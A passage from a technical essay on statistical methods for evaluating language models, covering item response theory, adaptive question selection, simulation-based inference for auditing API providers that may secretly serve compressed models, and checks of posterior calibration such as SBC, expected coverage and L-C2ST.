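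A more basic objection is that a single difficulty scale may not suit the tasks. In METR's follow-up work on video understanding, how long a task took humans was a poor predictor of whether models succeeded. A horizon in hours means little there, even if the curve can be fitted. Nguyen and Fithian note that an ability score on the test's own scale may still be useful in such cases. On the software tasks, their rescaled ability scores were almost identical to METR's published horizons.

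A single ability per language model may also be too few. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, fitted the Rasch model to 172 language models on 22 datasets. They scored it by how often it gave a higher probability to a correct answer than to a wrong one, where guessing scores 0.5. On held-out answers, it scored 0.83 with one ability per language model and 0.87 with a separate ability for each dataset. A single ability therefore captures most of what is predictable, although much of that comes from knowing which questions are hard. The two-parameter model did no better than the Rasch model, probably because there were too few language models to estimate the extra parameters.

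### Asking fewer questions

In the 40-task example, a one-hour task carried more information about h than a four-minute task. Item response theory measures this with the Fisher information, which in the two-parameter model is:

I = aⱼ² × P × (1 − P)

where P is the probability of a correct answer. It is highest at P = 0.5. With the slope known, a one-hour task in the example has 6.6 times the information of a four-minute task. Discrimination matters even more, because it enters as a square. A question with a = 2 can provide up to 16 times as much information as a question with a = 0.5.

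Fluid Benchmarking, by Hofmann and colleagues, estimates the model's ability after each answer and then asks the unused question that is most informative at that ability. They tested it with six benchmarks on versions of six language models saved at many stages of training. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, it gave more valid and more stable results than randomly chosen questions while asking one-fiftieth as many.

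Hofmann and colleagues measured validity by checking how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another benchmark of the same ability. With ten questions per benchmark, Fluid Benchmarking's predictions were off by 10.1 places on average, compared with 20.0 for another method that also picks ten questions. Against a stronger method with 143 questions, the errors were almost the same (8.6 and 8.7 places), but Fluid Benchmarking's scores still fluctuated less than a third as much from one saved version of a model to the next. Hofmann and colleagues attribute the higher validity to item response theory and the greater stability to the choice of questions.

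Choosing questions this way requires many models to have answered them already. Truong and colleagues trained a network to predict a question's difficulty from its text, so a new question can enter the test without any prior answers. They call this amortised calibration, although the network predicts difficulty, not a posterior for θ. They also trained a language model to write questions of a requested difficulty, for when the question bank has none near the tested model's ability. In their study, item response theory cut the number of questions needed for a reliable ability estimate by about half on average, and by more on some datasets.

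These methods let testers compare models that have answered different questions. With average scores, a model that received harder questions would look worse. But the comparison depends on the assumed curve being right. A tester who only asks questions near the 50% point collects almost no data on the rest of the curve, and so can't check its assumed shape or estimate the 80% point well. It is sensible to ask some questions at other difficulties too.

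Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues (2026), in *BayesAME*, estimate a different quantity, the score a model would get if it answered the whole benchmark. Their method works as follows:

1. Group together the questions on which earlier models had identical results.
2. Give the new model a separate ability for each group, with a normal prior under which groups with similar past results have similar abilities.
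3. Ask the question expected to reduce the uncertainty about the full score the most.
4. Update the abilities and repeat until the estimate has settled and its 95% interval is narrower than the tester's chosen limit.

The method treats each pass or fail as a normally distributed number, which is wrong for binary data but gives the posterior an exact formula. Cordero Encinar and colleagues also tried models designed for binary scores, but these needed approximations that made them slower and less accurate than the normal model.

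BayesAME was partly a response to Zhang and others, who in 2025 questioned whether choosing questions is better than drawing them at random, especially for a model stronger or weaker than all earlier ones. Cordero Encinar and colleagues tested both situations and report that several methods reliably improve on the average of a random sample. But BayesAME returns to random selection when many questions share the same past results, because choosing among large groups of such questions can make the estimate worse. It is also more accurate when it can use the probability the model gave to the right answer, which an auditor who sees only text usually can't obtain.

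All three methods save queries to the deployed model. A METR evaluation involves roughly 1,000 runs and usually takes at least one to two weeks, so those runs are the scarce resource. Using SNPE's multiple rounds would not reduce the number of runs needed.

### When the success curve has no usable likelihood

Some complications are less serious than they look. Suppose the tester runs the eight 16-hour tasks together, and there is a 5% chance that a shared tool is broken and all eight fail. The likelihood of no passes is then 0.95 times the usual binomial term plus 0.05. With β at 0.8, allowing for a broken tool reduces the likelihood ratio favouring a one-hour horizon over a four-hour one, given eight failures, from 3.2 to 2.8.

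The likelihood can also be simple when an agent retries tasks. If the agent gets three attempts at each task, the probability that it passes at least once is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃), where pᵢ is its chance of passing on attempt i after failing the earlier ones. If an agent keeps notes on its failures and uses them in later tasks, the likelihood is still a product of per-task probabilities, provided the log gives the order of the tasks and the model of the notes depends only on earlier results.

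The likelihood becomes intractable when such influences interact and the log omits them. An agent works inside a scaffold, a program that gives the model its tools and manages its steps. A scaffold might abandon a plan after several unproductive steps, switch to a strategy that uses fewer tokens when the token budget runs low, and carry the agent's notes from one task to the next. If the tester has only the five pass counts and the total number of tokens, the likelihood is then a sum over every possible sequence of steps in all 40 tasks. The number of tokens used on one task affects the next, so the sum doesn't split into 40 separate ones.

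A short program could still simulate this test. Its parameters might be h, β, the benefit of the notes and the chance that a step is unproductive. At ten milliseconds each, 100,000 simulations would take about 17 minutes on one processor, so single-round NPE would be practical if the tester can't get the step logs.

### One network for many versions

A company may give the same test to dozens of versions of a model. With the simple success curve, a trained network would save no computation, because 50 versions would require only 50 calculations of 51 likelihood values each. With the complicated scaffold, the company could train one amortised network on the 100,000 simulations and reuse it for every version. It could not reuse a network trained with SNPE in this way.

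If the network takes the number of tasks at each length as an input and also trains on unfinished tests, the tester can use it after every result to choose the next task. When there is no usable likelihood, a slower method might take longer to choose a task than the agent takes to complete it.

A trained network can be reused across model versions only if the versions share a simulator. METR first tries each model on a small set of practice tasks and chooses a scaffold to suit it, so two models may face the same tasks with different scaffolds. The simulations would have to cover every scaffold in use, with the scaffold as another input to the network. They would also have to cover abilities well beyond those of current models, because a network trained on horizons of up to 16 hours can't be relied on for a version with a 40-hour horizon.

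A network that processes one version at a time also treats the task difficulties as known, or averages over the same uncertainty every time. The joint model of Nguyen and Fithian instead uses all 26 models' results to estimate how hard each task is. If ten versions in a row fail a task that takes people one hour, the joint model estimates that the task is harder than its length suggests and gives the eleventh failure less weight. The network would give each failure full weight unless the company updated the simulator's task difficulties and retrained the network.

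## Problems in which every simulator run is a model call

The tests of behavioural rates and capability thresholds either had a usable likelihood or needed only a simulator that runs in milliseconds. Simulations take far longer in arrangement B, where the simulator is a copy of the deployed model or a stand-in for it, and in arrangement C, where a language model is one part of a larger simulation. The simulations SNPE saves should therefore matter most in these two arrangements.

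As of December 2026, no published study appears to use rejection ABC, NPE or SNPE to estimate a hidden property of a deployed language model. *G-Sim* uses NPE, but its language model only writes the simulator.

The closest application is by Cortinovis, Battaglia and Caron (2026), in *SLICE*, who use neural ratio estimation. Their θ is the share of requests that a provider secretly sends to a cheaper model. For each candidate share, the method simulates K replies, scores them and the real reply with the network, and computes:

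factor = (K + 1) × score of the real reply / total score of all K + 1 replies

If the candidate share is correct, the real reply is interchangeable with the simulated ones, so the factor averages 1 however bad the network is. The method multiplies the factors from successive replies and rules out a candidate, at 95% confidence, when the product reaches 20. Eight factors of 1.5 would be enough. The auditor can check after every reply and stop at any time, but gets the set of shares the method has not ruled out, not a posterior. The study used replies from real models but simulated the routing.

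Bortolato (2026), in *Betting against the simulator*, uses the same kind of factor to test whether a simulator matches a real system. Her version remains valid when the auditor chooses each prompt based on earlier replies. In an audit of a language model service, choosing prompts this way reduced the number of queries by up to 61%.

### Testing whether a provider serves the advertised model

Suppose a provider sells access to an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The provider could cut its costs by secretly answering some requests with a compressed copy, which stores each weight in 4 or 8 bits instead of the usual 16. An auditor can run the original model and compare its responses with the provider's.

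*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* does this as follows:

1. Send each of 100 ordinary prompts to the provider once.
2. Generate 100 responses to each prompt with the auditor's own copy.
3. Score every response by finding how high each of its words ranked among the copy's most probable next words, and averaging the logarithms of those ranks.
4. For each prompt, compute the share of the copy's responses that score lower than the provider's.

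If the provider serves the same model with the same settings, the share in step 4 is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The test raises an alarm if the 100 shares are spread too unevenly across that range.

The researchers simulated providers that sent anywhere from none to all of their traffic to a compressed copy of the model, and averaged the test's chance of raising an alarm over that range. A test that couldn't tell the two models apart would average about 0.05, its false-alarm rate.

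| Model | 4-bit copy | 8-bit copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.642 | 0.132 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.586 | 0.049 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.392 | 0.049 |

With 100 queries, the test could not distinguish the 8-bit copies of Mistral and Gemma from the originals. On live services, it detected a difference in Llama from two providers in at least 96% of trials.

A test can raise an alarm without identifying the difference that caused it. A competing test in the same study flagged Mistral on one service every time because the service dropped a space at the start of each response. But a customer who wants a refund needs to know how much of the traffic went to a cheaper model.

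### Estimating the share and the temperature

We can recast the audit as an estimation problem in which θ has two parts, the share of traffic ρ that goes to the compressed copy and the temperature T. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes the provider's responses as a mixture:

served responses = (1 − ρ) × advertised model + ρ × substitute

The auditor aims to estimate ρ and identify the substitute, but doesn't audit temperature, because a provider that bills by the token gains nothing by changing it. However, *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest providers also differ in how they serve a model, so the simulator has to include temperature even if the auditor only cares about ρ.

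Suppose responses from the original model have an average score of 1.0 at a temperature of 0.5, the average rises by 0.12 for each 0.1 of temperature, and the compressed copy scores 0.3 higher. An observed average of 1.06 then fits a provider that sends 20% of traffic to the compressed copy at a temperature of 0.5, but it fits an honest provider that uses a temperature of 0.55 equally well.

The auditor can distinguish a substituted model from a change of temperature by using a second summary, the share of responses with extreme scores, alongside the average score. *API-TAIL* relies on the fact that some of a substitute's responses remain unusual for the advertised model across temperatures, whereas a change of temperature affects all the responses.

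The simulator must also imitate how the provider assigns requests to models. In *KBF* (2026), each request contains up to ten questions and the provider sends the whole request to one model, so its answers count as one observation. A simulator that picked a model separately for each question would make the posterior too narrow. KBF also warns that its estimate may not represent the provider's overall traffic if the routing depends on a request's content or on signs of an audit. For example, an auditor who asks only hard questions would not detect a provider that sends only easy questions to the compressed copy.

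### When the auditor can calculate the likelihood

If the auditor has the weights of both the original and the compressed copy, the likelihood is available:

p(x | ρ, T) = Π [(1 − ρ) × p_original(xᵢ | T) + ρ × p_compressed(xᵢ | T)]

where the product runs over the responses xᵢ. Each model supplies the probability of every word, and multiplying these gives the probability of a whole response. With 200 responses, the auditor needs 400 scoring passes, one per response with each model. The passes don't have to be repeated for other temperatures, because the temperature only rescales the models' raw scores for the possible next words, known as logits:

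p(word | T) = exp(logit of word / T) / Σ exp(logit / T)

For example, if a model chooses between two words with logits of 2 and 0, and picks the first word in 95 of 100 trials, the best estimate of the temperature T is 2 / ln 19, or about 0.68.

In *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models*, Mikhaylovskiy (2026) tested this method on text from small and medium-sized models. At mid-range temperatures, the estimates were close to the true value for most models. At low temperatures, different settings produce the same text, so it is impossible to tell from the text which one the provider used. The estimates were also inaccurate at high temperatures, for unclear reasons.

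The mixture formula also shows how many queries the audit needs. If ρ is small and T is known, the standard deviation of the estimated share is approximately:

1 / √(n × D)

where n is the number of responses and D is the average of (p_compressed / p_original − 1)² over responses from the original model. Suppose each word contributes 0.003 to this difference, so that D is 1.003^L − 1 for responses of L words. With 200 responses of 30 words, D is 0.094 and the standard deviation is 23 percentage points, which makes the estimate almost useless. With 200 responses of 200 words, it is 8 points. An auditor who pays per request should therefore ask for long responses.

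The likelihood is intractable if the model reasons at length before it answers and the provider shows only the answer, because the probability of an answer is then a sum over every chain of reasoning that could lead to it. An auditor also can't calculate the likelihood if the only reference is a paid service that returns text without probabilities. In both cases, the auditor can still generate responses at chosen settings, so simulation-based inference is useful.

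### Storing responses and resampling them

Each simulated test in this audit contains 200 responses. *API-TAIL* reports paying less than 16 cents for 200 requests, so we assume 0.08 cents per call. Rejection ABC with 100,000 simulated tests would take 20 million calls and cost $16,000. SNPE with four rounds of 500 tests would take 400,000 calls and cost $320.

However, the auditor doesn't need new responses for every simulated test. A cheaper design generates a bank of responses in advance:

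1. Choose 11 temperatures from 0 to 1.
2. For each prompt, generate 20 responses at each temperature with the original model and 20 with the compressed copy.
3. Compute and store the score of every response.
4. To simulate a test at a given ρ and T, pick the compressed copy with probability ρ for each prompt, then draw one of its 20 stored scores at that temperature. Otherwise, draw one of the original model's.

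The bank takes 200 × 11 × 2 × 20 = 88,000 calls. Step 4 makes no model calls, so a laptop can repeat it 100,000 times.

| Design | Simulated tests | Model calls | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rejection ABC with new responses | 100,000 | 20 million | $16,000 |
| SNPE with new responses | 2,000 | 400,000 | $320 |
| Stored responses with any method | Any number | 88,000 | $70 |

SNPE no longer has an advantage once the auditor has the bank. With two summary statistics, rejection ABC is practical, and single-round NPE can train on as many simulated tests as necessary. The auditor can also reuse the bank for every provider of the same model, as long as the prompts stay the same.

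The bank works well here because changing ρ only changes how often the program picks each model, so the auditor can simulate any ρ between 0 and 1 without collecting new responses. The auditor can interpolate for temperatures between the 11 stored ones.

The 20 stored responses are a random sample, so they introduce an error that resampling cannot remove. For the average score, this error is 1/√20, or 22%, of the random error in the provider's 200 responses. The combined error is only 2.5% larger than the provider's error alone. With one stored response per setting, it would be 41% larger. Estimating the frequency of rare responses takes more stored responses.

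Each added setting multiplies the size of the bank. If the auditor also wants to distinguish ten possible system prompts and five rules for excluding improbable words, the bank needs 4.4 million calls, which cost $3,520. SNPE would then be cheaper if it still needed only a few thousand simulated tests, because it would soon stop simulating at implausible settings. The auditor could apply the same idea to the bank by storing a few responses for each combination of settings, computing a rough posterior, and adding responses only where the posterior is high.

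### Simulated customers

Storage can also work in arrangement C. In the airline example, one simulated log of 500 conversations takes 10,000 calls, which would cost $8 at the same price. SNPE with 1,000 simulated logs would cost $8,000.

But suppose customers differ only in whether they give up after one unhelpful answer and whether they misremember the booking number, so there are four types. The airline could simulate five conversations for each type on each of the 500 tasks, which takes 200,000 calls and costs $160. It could then simulate a log with any mix of these types by drawing from the stored conversations.

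If a trait varies by degree, such as how many unhelpful answers a customer will tolerate, the airline may need too many customer types. It could instead use neural likelihood estimation, which needs single conversations of 20 model calls each rather than whole logs.

Both shortcuts require that the conversations don't influence one another. In a simulated market or social network, each agent's action changes what the others see next, so a response from one run may make no sense in another. These simulations have to run from start to finish for each θ, and SNPE is most useful for them.

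### Populations of language model agents

*Multi-Agent LLM Simulation as Approximate Posterior Inference Demands a Probabilistic Calibration Standard*, a position paper at ICML 2026, argues that researchers should treat the mix of strategies agents adopt in such simulations as a set of draws from a posterior over the population's hidden parameters, given the environment and the prompts. Researchers usually report this mix as if it were a direct measurement.

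The paper supports this with three small experiments on a stylised population of 25 agents. In the first, the total variation distance between the simulated and true mixes of strategies (0 for identical distributions, 1 for distributions that don't overlap) fell from 0.21 after one round to 0.008 after 100. In the second, raising the temperature from 1 to 3 increased the distance from 0.008 to 0.057, and the simulation converged precisely on the wrong mix. Running it for longer would therefore make the result look more reliable without making it more accurate.

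The third experiment used simulation-based calibration, which checks a method's posteriors on simulated data with known parameters. The calibration statistic, which should stay below 16.9, was between 5 and 10 with the correct temperature and above 1,500 with the wrong one. The paper recommends that researchers report a summary of the posterior, its sensitivity to the prior, a calibration check, and whether the data can identify the parameters.

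These are sensible requirements, but the paper uses "posterior" in a different sense from SNPE. Its posterior depends on the environment and the prompts, not on observations of real people. An airline that simulated customers this way would learn the assumptions about them built into the language model. To learn about its actual customers, it would have to compare its logs with simulations at many values of θ.

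That comparison would be expensive. If each agent makes one call per round, a run with 25 agents and 100 rounds takes 2,500 calls and costs $2. A study with 1,000 runs would cost $2,000, and one with 100,000 runs would cost $200,000.

### Evidence from economic models

Economists face a similar problem with agent-based models. Dyer, Cannon and colleagues tested neural methods on the Brock–Hommes model of an asset market in *Black-box Bayesian inference for agent-based models* (2024). Traders in this model switch between four ways of forecasting the price, depending on which has worked best. The researchers estimated four parameters of the forecasting rules from 100 time steps of prices. The model has a tractable likelihood, so they could compare each method's posterior with an accurate one.

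| Method | Simulator runs | Distance from the accurate posterior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ABC, comparing the distribution of prices | 150,000 | 0.690 |
| SMC-ABC, comparing patterns in the prices | 100,000 | 0.695 |
| SMC-ABC, hand-picked summaries | 100,000 | 0.541 |
| SNPE, hand-picked summaries | 10,000 | 0.336 |
| SNPE, learned summaries | 10,000 | 0.477 |
| Sequential neural ratio estimation, learned summaries | 10,000 | 0.241 |

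The distance is the Wasserstein distance, roughly how far the draws from one posterior would have to move to become draws from the other. SNPE did better than SMC-ABC while using the same hand-picked summaries and a tenth of the runs. It also did better with those summaries than with ones it learned from the raw prices. At $2 per run, the tenfold reduction would save $180,000.

In a second problem with three parameters, the neural methods with 1,000 runs beat ABC with a million. This comparison exaggerates the gain because the ABC method ignored the order of the prices and wrongly assumed that their distribution stayed the same over time. The overall change in the logarithm of each of the three prices is a sufficient summary for this problem. Rejection ABC would probably have needed far fewer than a million runs if it had used those three numbers.

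### Adapting a trained network

An analyst who changes the simulator may be able to adapt the old network. Zhang and colleagues trained networks with SNPE on 10,000 runs, then adapted them to related problems with 2,500 new runs each. In the Brock–Hommes model, the traders in the new problem were half as sensitive to differences in performance. Zhang and colleagues compared updating all the network's weights with three restricted kinds of update.

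Reusing earlier training improved one measure in the Brock–Hommes model and made little difference in another model. In the Brock–Hommes model, the adapted networks had median Wasserstein distances of 0.14 to 0.29, compared with 0.71 for a new network trained on the same 2,500 runs. On a second measure, the new network scored 0.58, within the adapted networks' range of 0.49 to 0.65. In the other model, where only the observation changed, the distances were 0.21 to 0.28 with adaptation and 0.23 with a new network.

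The original 10,000 runs also count towards the total. If a new network would need 10,000 runs for each problem, adapting the old one takes more runs for a single problem (12,500 in total against 10,000) but fewer for two or more.

### Replacing runs with generated data

*Simulation-Efficient Double-Flow Neural Posterior Estimation for Agent-Based Models* instead uses a network to generate some of the training data. In each round, the method runs the simulator a limited number of times and trains a network to compress each run into a summary of eight numbers. A second network learns to generate these summaries from θ, and the method trains the posterior network on both real and generated summaries.

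With 1,000 simulator runs and 9,000 generated summaries, the average Wasserstein distance on one version of the Brock–Hommes model was 0.31, compared with 0.40 for SNPE with 10,000 runs. On a noisier version, the average was 0.15, compared with 0.18 for SNPE, but the median was no better than SNPE's. Total computing time fell from over an hour to 10 minutes on the first version and 16 minutes on the second. Each comparison used a single simulated observation, so the results may not hold for other observations.

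The generated summaries may not be the main reason for the improvement. In a control, the researchers kept the compression network and the real runs fixed and varied only whether the posterior network received generated summaries. On one of the accuracy measures, adding them improved nine of ten results in the first version but worsened eight of ten in the noisier one. Generated data can't contain information about the simulator that the real runs lack. An analyst with 1,000 expensive runs should therefore try a better way of summarising them before adding generated summaries.

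### Training on a cheaper simulator first

Multifidelity inference gets new information from a second simulator that is cheaper but less accurate. The analyst trains a network on many cheap runs, then continues training it on a few expensive ones. Suppose a small language model costs a twentieth as much as the large one, so a run with 25 agents costs 10 cents instead of $2. Then 10,000 cheap runs and 500 expensive ones would cost $2,000 in total, whereas 10,000 expensive runs would cost $20,000.

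A related method, multilevel inference, uses the simulator that needs less compute to estimate the training loss, and a few pairs of runs, one from each simulator, to estimate how much the loss differs between them. The Double-Flow paper cites a 2025 study by Hikida and colleagues as evidence that this can improve accuracy for a fixed amount of compute. The estimate of the difference is most precise when the two runs in a pair use the same random numbers and behave alike. This may be hard to arrange with two language models, because their transcripts can diverge completely after the first different word.

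In either method, the small model's data should respond to θ in a similar way to the large model's, even if the data themselves differ. Suppose θ is how strongly agents prefer to copy their neighbours. If agents run on the small model always copy 10 percentage points more often than agents run on the large one, a few runs of the large model are enough to correct the difference. But if the large model's agents suddenly all agree once θ passes 0.6 and the small model's never do, the analyst needs enough runs of the large model around 0.6 to discover the jump. The two simulators should also be similarly random, because their randomness determines how wide the posterior is.

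Mikhaylovskiy provides some evidence on how well one language model can stand in for another. He estimated the temperature of one model's text using a different model's probabilities. Qwen3-8B estimated the temperature of text from the smaller Qwen3-4B almost as well as a model does for its own text. Some models, including several trained to reason, consistently overestimated the temperature, an error that an analyst could correct with a few runs. For other pairs, the relationship between estimated and true temperature was S-shaped, so an analyst would need runs across the whole temperature range. Gemma 3 1B's estimates for text from Qwen3-14B had little or no correlation with the true temperature. Pairs from the same family generally did better, so a smaller model from the large model's family is a reasonable first choice as a stand-in.

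To test whether the cheap runs helped, the analyst can set aside 100 of the 500 expensive runs and train two networks, one on the remaining 400 and one on those 400 plus the cheap runs. If adding the cheap runs doesn't lower the loss on the 100 held-out runs, the small model is a poor stand-in for this problem.

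## Checking whether an estimated posterior can be trusted

If the simulator is right, analysts only need to check whether the method has found the posterior that the simulator implies. Even without an exact posterior for comparison, they can test the method on simulated data, because they know which θ produced it.

A single simulated test proves little. If the true rate is 3% and the network's 95% interval runs from 4% to 9%, the network may be wrong, or this may be one of the 5% of cases in which a correct interval misses the true rate. A network whose intervals are all far too wide would pass the same test because its interval would contain the true rate.

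### Simulation-based calibration

Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, describe a procedure for combining many such tests. Simulation-based calibration (SBC) works as follows:

1. Draw a value θ* from the prior and simulate data from it.
2. Give the data to the method and draw, say, 99 values from the posterior it returns.
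3. Count how many of the 99 are smaller than θ*. This count is the rank of θ*, a number from 0 to 99.
4. Repeat with new values of θ* and plot a histogram of the ranks.

If the method is correct, the histogram should be flat. Given the simulated data, θ* is a draw from the true posterior. A correct method's 99 draws come from the same distribution, so θ* is equally likely to have any rank among them.

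The next table shows how many ranks would fall in each fifth of the range, on average, in 100 simulated tests with normal posteriors.

| Estimated posterior | 0–19 | 20–39 | 40–59 | 60–79 | 80–99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Half the correct width | 34 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 34 |
| Twice the correct width | 5 | 26 | 38 | 26 | 5 |
| Too high by half a standard deviation | 36 | 23 | 18 | 14 | 9 |

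A posterior that is too narrow produces a U-shaped rank histogram, because θ* often falls below or above nearly all the draws. One that is too wide produces a hump in the middle, and a biased one produces a slope. Draws from Markov chain Monte Carlo can also cause spikes at both ends if successive draws are similar, so Talts and colleagues keep only widely spaced draws.

Even with a correct method, each count varies by chance between about 12 and 28. A hundred tests can therefore detect a posterior half as wide as it should be, but not one that is 10% too narrow, because that would put only about 22 ranks in the first group. Talts and colleagues used 10,000 tests in most of their experiments.

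The result also depends on which values of θ are common under the prior. In a model of HIV prevalence in Kenya, Talts and colleagues found a slight bias in INLA, a fast approximate method. They considered it a good approximation for a country with a prevalence of about 5.4%, but unsuitable at 0.1%, where most of the counts would be zero. Likewise, a method that works when an auditor studies common behaviours may not work for rare ones.

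SBC can show that a posterior is imperfect, but not how much the imperfection matters. Delaunoy (2024), in *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*, trained several methods on 10,000 simulations of a falling feather and ran SBC with 1,000 tests. NPE failed (p = 0.00003) and neural ratio estimation passed (p = 0.22). But NPE's posteriors were closer to the truth on average, giving the true parameters about 1.9 times the density that neural ratio estimation gave them.

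### Expected coverage

Expected coverage at the 95% level is the share of simulated tests in which the method's 95% region contains θ*, the parameter value used to simulate the data. Coverage at other levels is defined the same way. The region is usually the smallest one that holds 95% of the estimated posterior. An analyst can check whether it contains θ* by drawing values from the estimated posterior and counting how many have a higher density than θ*. If fewer than 95% do, θ* is in the region.

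Expected coverage is SBC with ranks computed from the estimated posterior density instead of the parameter values. Because the density depends on all the parameters, expected coverage can detect errors that SBC misses when it ranks each parameter separately. For example, a network might estimate each of two behavioural rates correctly but fail to learn that they tend to be high together. However, Deistler and colleagues point out that expected coverage can't identify which parameter is responsible for a failure.

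Coverage also distinguishes between errors that the 2021 benchmark's classifier score does not. A normal posterior that is too wide by a factor of 1.27 gets the same score as one that is too narrow by that factor, but 95% intervals from the first contain the true value 98.7% of the time, and those from the second only 87.7%.

### A network that ignores the data

If training fails completely and the network returns the prior whatever the data, it will still pass both checks. In SBC, θ* and the 99 draws all come from the prior, so every rank is equally likely. In the coverage check, 95% of the values of θ* fall in the prior's 95% region.

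Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022), in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, show that simulation-based calibration (SBC) can detect a posterior that ignores some or all of the data if the analyst ranks a quantity that depends on the data as well as on θ. They recommend the likelihood. In their example, ranking the likelihood took a handful of simulations to detect a posterior equal to the prior, and about 20 to detect one that ignored one of three data points.

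Users of simulation-based inference usually can't compute the likelihood, but they can rank a simpler quantity. For instance, the auditor could rank θ when a simulated test gives more than 100 flags in 200 responses, and −θ otherwise. If the network returns a uniform prior, θ* will usually be above most of the draws when there are many flags and below most of them when there are few. Reversing the sign when there are few flags puts nearly all the ranks in the upper half, so the histogram is no longer flat.

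Errors can also cancel in less extreme cases. Suppose the auditor's 95% intervals contain the truth only 80% of the time when the rate is below 10%, but 96.7% of the time when it is higher. With a uniform prior, nine in ten tests have a rate above 10%, so the overall coverage is 95% even though the intervals are unreliable at the low rates the auditor cares about.

### Testing at the actual observation

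Linhart, Gramfort and Rodrigues (2023), in *L-C2ST*, present a test of the posterior for one particular observation. The local classifier two-sample test (L-C2ST) adapts the benchmark's classifier score to problems without a known posterior:

1. Draw new values of θ from the prior and simulate data x from each.
2. For each x, draw another θ from the network's posterior.
3. Train a classifier to distinguish the original pairs of θ and x from those with the network's θ.
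4. Draw many values from the network's posterior for the actual observation, give each to the classifier with that observation, and measure how far its probabilities are from 0.5.
5. Retrain the classifier with the labels shuffled to see how large a difference can arise by chance.

At any given x, the original values of θ follow the true posterior, so the analyst doesn't need to calculate it. The classifier's output also shows where the error lies. If the true density at a rate of 5% is three times the network's estimate, the ideal classifier gives a probability of 0.75 that a pair with that rate is original.

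Linhart and colleagues tested a network trained with NPE on 50,000 simulations of brain signals. SBC, applied to each of the four parameters separately, detected no error. Expected coverage detected an error but could not show which observations it affected. L-C2ST, using 10,000 further simulations, showed that the error was smallest when one parameter was near the middle of its range and grew towards the edges. A misbehaviour rate near zero is near the edge of a uniform prior, so an auditor's network could also have larger errors there.

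However, the test can miss errors that its classifier fails to detect. On one five-parameter problem, Linhart and colleagues found that L-C2ST's measure of error fell much faster with additional training simulations than a measure based on samples from the true posterior, so it missed errors that remained. The test can also need many simulations. For the crab nerve circuit, Deistler and colleagues used 300 simulations for SBC and expected coverage but 20,000 for L-C2ST.

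If there is only one count to match, rejection ABC provides a simpler local check. The auditor can compare draws from the network's posterior with the values of θ that ABC accepts when it requires an exact match.

### Why overconfidence is the worse error

A method is overconfident if its credible regions contain the truth less often than their stated probability. Suppose a company will release a model only if the 95% upper bound on its misbehaviour rate is below 5%. If 6 of 200 responses are flagged, the exact upper bound is 5.8%, so the company should not release the model.

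A network whose posterior is half the correct width on the log-odds scale would give a bound of 4.4%, and the company would release the model. If the company regularly relied on such bounds, the true rate would exceed the bound about one time in five instead of one in 20. A posterior with twice the correct width would give a bound of 11%. The company might then delay a safe model or pay for unnecessary responses, but the 11% bound, unlike the 4.4% one, would give it a reason to investigate further.

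Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, make a similar argument about science. Wrongly excluding a plausible value can misdirect research, while failing to exclude an implausible one does less harm. They conclude that estimated posteriors should err towards being too wide rather than too narrow at any simulation budget. Returning the prior would meet this requirement, so they also recommend measuring how much information the posterior adds to the prior.

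An auditor who needs an upper bound should test that bound directly, because a 95% region can have correct coverage even if θ* is above the region every time it misses. With 99 posterior draws, a rank of 95 or more means that θ* is above the 95% bound. In 200 tests, this should happen about ten times if the posterior is correct, and about 41 times if the posterior is half the correct width. Checking a 99.9% bound would take thousands of tests, because a correct bound fails only about once in 1,000.

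### How the methods performed

Hermans and colleagues measured expected coverage on seven problems, using budgets of 1,024 to 131,072 simulations. They tested rejection ABC, SMC-ABC, NPE, neural ratio estimation, and the sequential versions of posterior, ratio and likelihood estimation.

| Problem | What the methods estimate | Time for 1,000 simulations | Methods tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
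| SLCP, an artificial problem | Two of five parameters | 0.2 seconds | All |
| Particle collisions | One physical constant | 0.2 seconds | All |
| Queue | Three parameters of arrival and service times | 0.2 seconds | All |
| Predators and prey | The predators' parameters | 19 seconds | All but sequential likelihood estimation |
| Epidemic on a grid | Infection and recovery rates | 9 seconds | All but sequential likelihood estimation |
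| Gravitational waves | Masses of two black holes | 9 minutes | NPE and ratio estimation |
| Stellar streams | Mass of dark matter particles | 11 hours | NPE and ratio estimation |

They tested each amortised network on at least 5,000 simulated observations. For ABC and the sequential methods, they repeated the whole analysis for each of 300 observations at each budget. This took about 2,800 days of processor time per method, compared with 200 for an amortised one. On the last two problems, simulation was too slow to test the non-amortised methods.

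Every method was overconfident on at least one problem. It was most pronounced with small simulation budgets and in non-amortised methods such as SNPE, which is used mainly to save simulations. Larger budgets didn't guarantee adequate coverage.

Hermans and colleagues suggest that the rounds themselves may cause some of the overconfidence, because each round may concentrate the estimated posterior further around an early mistake.

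The result for ABC is more surprising, because a tolerance usually widens the posterior. But a large tolerance can also shift it, as in the 6-in-200 example, and estimating a region from about 100 accepted draws adds error. Hermans and colleagues used a basic version of ABC that compared the raw data without regression adjustment, so well-chosen summaries might have given better coverage.

Too few simulations can make NPE's intervals too wide rather than too narrow, as happened in the steel problem that Frazier and colleagues studied. Since the direction of the error depends on the problem, an analyst can't correct it by widening every posterior by a standard amount.

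### Making posteriors less confident

The easiest remedy is an ensemble, in which the analyst trains several networks on the same simulations, each from different random starting weights, and averages their posteriors. Suppose the correct posterior has a standard deviation of 0.40 on the log-odds scale, but each network's posterior has a standard deviation of only 0.32. If the networks' means differ with a standard deviation of 0.24, this disagreement widens the average posterior to a standard deviation of √(0.32² + 0.24²) = 0.40.

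In tests by Hermans and colleagues, ensembles of five networks consistently had higher coverage than their members had on average, and larger ensembles had higher coverage still. Some ensembles remained overconfident, because averaging can't correct a mistake that all the networks share. Training each network on a different random resample of the simulations did not always help, perhaps because each network then had fewer distinct simulations to learn from.

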